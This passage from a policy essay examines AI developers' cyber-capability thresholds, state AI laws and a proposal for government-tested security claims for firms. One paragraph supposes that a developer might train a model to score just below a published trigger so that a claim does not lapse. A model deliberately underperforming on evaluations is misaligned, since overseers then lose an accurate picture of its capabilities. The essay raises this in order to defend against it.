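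| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | None |
| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Meta | Automatically takes over a company-sized network protected by best practice | Full patching and multi-factor login, as examples |

Meta's wording is the closest to a test of existing controls. A model that took over fully patched networks protected by multi-factor authentication would cross Meta's threshold, and this would also be evidence that patching and multi-factor authentication are not enough. OpenAI's wording is less precise. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes OpenAI's High level partly as the ability to write zero-day exploits for "well-defended systems", while the version in the table refers to "reasonably hardened" ones. A firm with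 a Cyber Essentials certificate could not tell whether its systems met either description. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges limited consensus on what counts as best practice in security.

OpenAI (2026) announced in its safety documentation that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical, its highest threshold. It responded with stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and more monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and it controls access to the less restricted version through a programme called Daybreak. These measures are a sensible response to a Critical rating, but they don't protect a firm once attackers have a comparable model from another source.

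None of the listed thresholds requires a developer to find out how many organisations are hardened or how well their defences work. Google DeepMind would need some idea of this to estimate "expected harm", and a second Meta threshold depends on whether a model can exploit serious new flaws before defenders patch them. Neither definition specifies how to measure these facts about defenders.

The Forum recommends updating threat models as the balance between attackers and defenders changes. But it discusses only those measures outside the model that developers can support, such as sharing information about attacks or giving defenders access to better tools. It also advises developers to check that their mitigations, meaning the safeguards they build themselves, reduce risk to acceptable levels.

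Developers can't inspect other organisations' networks, so a government that relies on developers' frameworks also needs evidence from other sources, such as the agency that certifies those organisations.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, do not require this evidence either. They require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but let each developer choose its own capability thresholds.

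SB 53 covers the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't specify how probable such an incident may be before a developer has to act. The law also requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. At AISI's February 2026 rate, the length of tasks models can complete would grow almost sixfold in that time.

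### Secrecy, cost and simplicity

Publishing a precise claim would tell attackers, for instance, that $1,000 is not enough, and they might try $5,000. But they can learn this by trying, and the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy is already public. The route into a particular network or the name of a firm that failed would help them far more. Evaluators can give those details to the firm and the NCSC and publish only the terms and the totals. If a trial uncovers a flaw in widely used software, the agency could withdraw the claim immediately and explain why only after a patch is available.

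Developers could also exploit a published trigger. If a claim lapses whenever a model beats a certain score, a developer that wants to avoid bad publicity might train its model to stay just below that score. Evaluators can make this harder by publishing the rule but keeping the test tasks secret.

Cost is a more serious difficulty. Sixty trials at $1,000 each would cost at most $60,000 in model use, but building the target networks could cost far more. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy. At that rate, a team building 60 networks one after another would need 25 years. Copying the networks of real firms, or generating many variations on one design, would be cheaper but still require specialist staff. Few agencies could repeat the whole exercise for every new model.

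Evaluators would need all 60 trials only for a claim that keeps passing, and a false claim usually costs little to catch. If the true success rate were 20%, they would see their first success after five trials on average, for no more than about $5,000, and could then stop and withdraw the claim. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that ends an evaluation when further runs would add little. An agency that can't afford even this much testing could still recommend the basics as the best measures available, which needs much less evidence than calling them enough.

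Public advice has to stay simple, because a bakery owner won't read about confidence intervals, but it can still rest on a detailed claim. Shoppers understand the use-by date on a packet of chicken without seeing the laboratory results behind it. Advice can also be both short and specific. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's December message to IT teams as advice to reduce what they expose to the internet and patch in hours. A firm can check whether it patches in hours, which it can't do with advice to have strong fundamentals.

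The public version of the invented claim could read, "Keep your certificate up to date. We tested these measures in January and will report again by 30 June." If the next trials went badly, the agency would have to replace that message with instructions, such as which systems to take offline first. It should write those instructions before the trials begin, because firms will need them on the day it withdraws the claim.
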